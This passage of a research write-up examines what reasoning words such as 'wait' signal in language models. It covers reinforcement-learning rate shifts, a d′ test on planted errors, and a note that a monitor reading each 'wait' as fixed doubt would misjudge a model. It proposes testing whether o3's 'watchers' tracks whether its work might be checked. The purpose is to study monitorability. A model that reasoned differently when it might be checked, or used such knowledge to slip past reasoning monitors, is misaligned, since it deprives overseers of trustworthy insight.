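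Kou and colleagues also taught the word "wait" to a small Qwen model that lacked it, by training the model on 512 solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it wrote the word zero times in about three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, so the word was evidently not necessary for that improvement. In OLMo-3, which had acquired "wait" before reinforcement learning, the rate rose from 4.9 to 12.4. Training can therefore remove the same word or make it more common, depending on the model and the method.

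### Testing what a word signals

To find out what "wait" signalled in OLMo-3, Kou and colleagues gave the model pairs of partial solutions. One contained an arithmetic error that they had inserted, and the other did not. They recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences, and calculated

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A value of 0 would mean that the word is equally common with and without an error.

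| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" without an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

"Wait" became a better signal of errors, but the model also wrote it more readily when nothing was wrong. A monitor that treated each "wait" as a fixed amount of doubt would misread one of the two versions of the model. An advantage of this test is that nobody has to judge what the model meant. When Kou and colleagues had a language model judge whether sentences were real revisions, its labels showed a fall in real revisions over training, while human experts found a rise.

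Researchers could adapt this method to "watchers" by giving o3 pairs of tasks that differ only in whether someone might check the result, and counting how often it uses the word in each. If the word has a consistent private sense for o3, the counts should clearly differ. Researchers could also apply plug-in evaluation to the reasoning itself, by replacing "watchers" with "people who might check this" partway through and letting the model continue. If its later steps changed no more than they do after an ordinary paraphrase, the translation would be good.

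Asking a model directly what its odd words mean may be less informative. One participant in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* found that models seemed confused when a user's message contained words like "illusions". Another objected that OpenAI's models treat messages and their own reasoning as separate channels, so a model could use a word consistently in one channel but be unable to explain it in the other.
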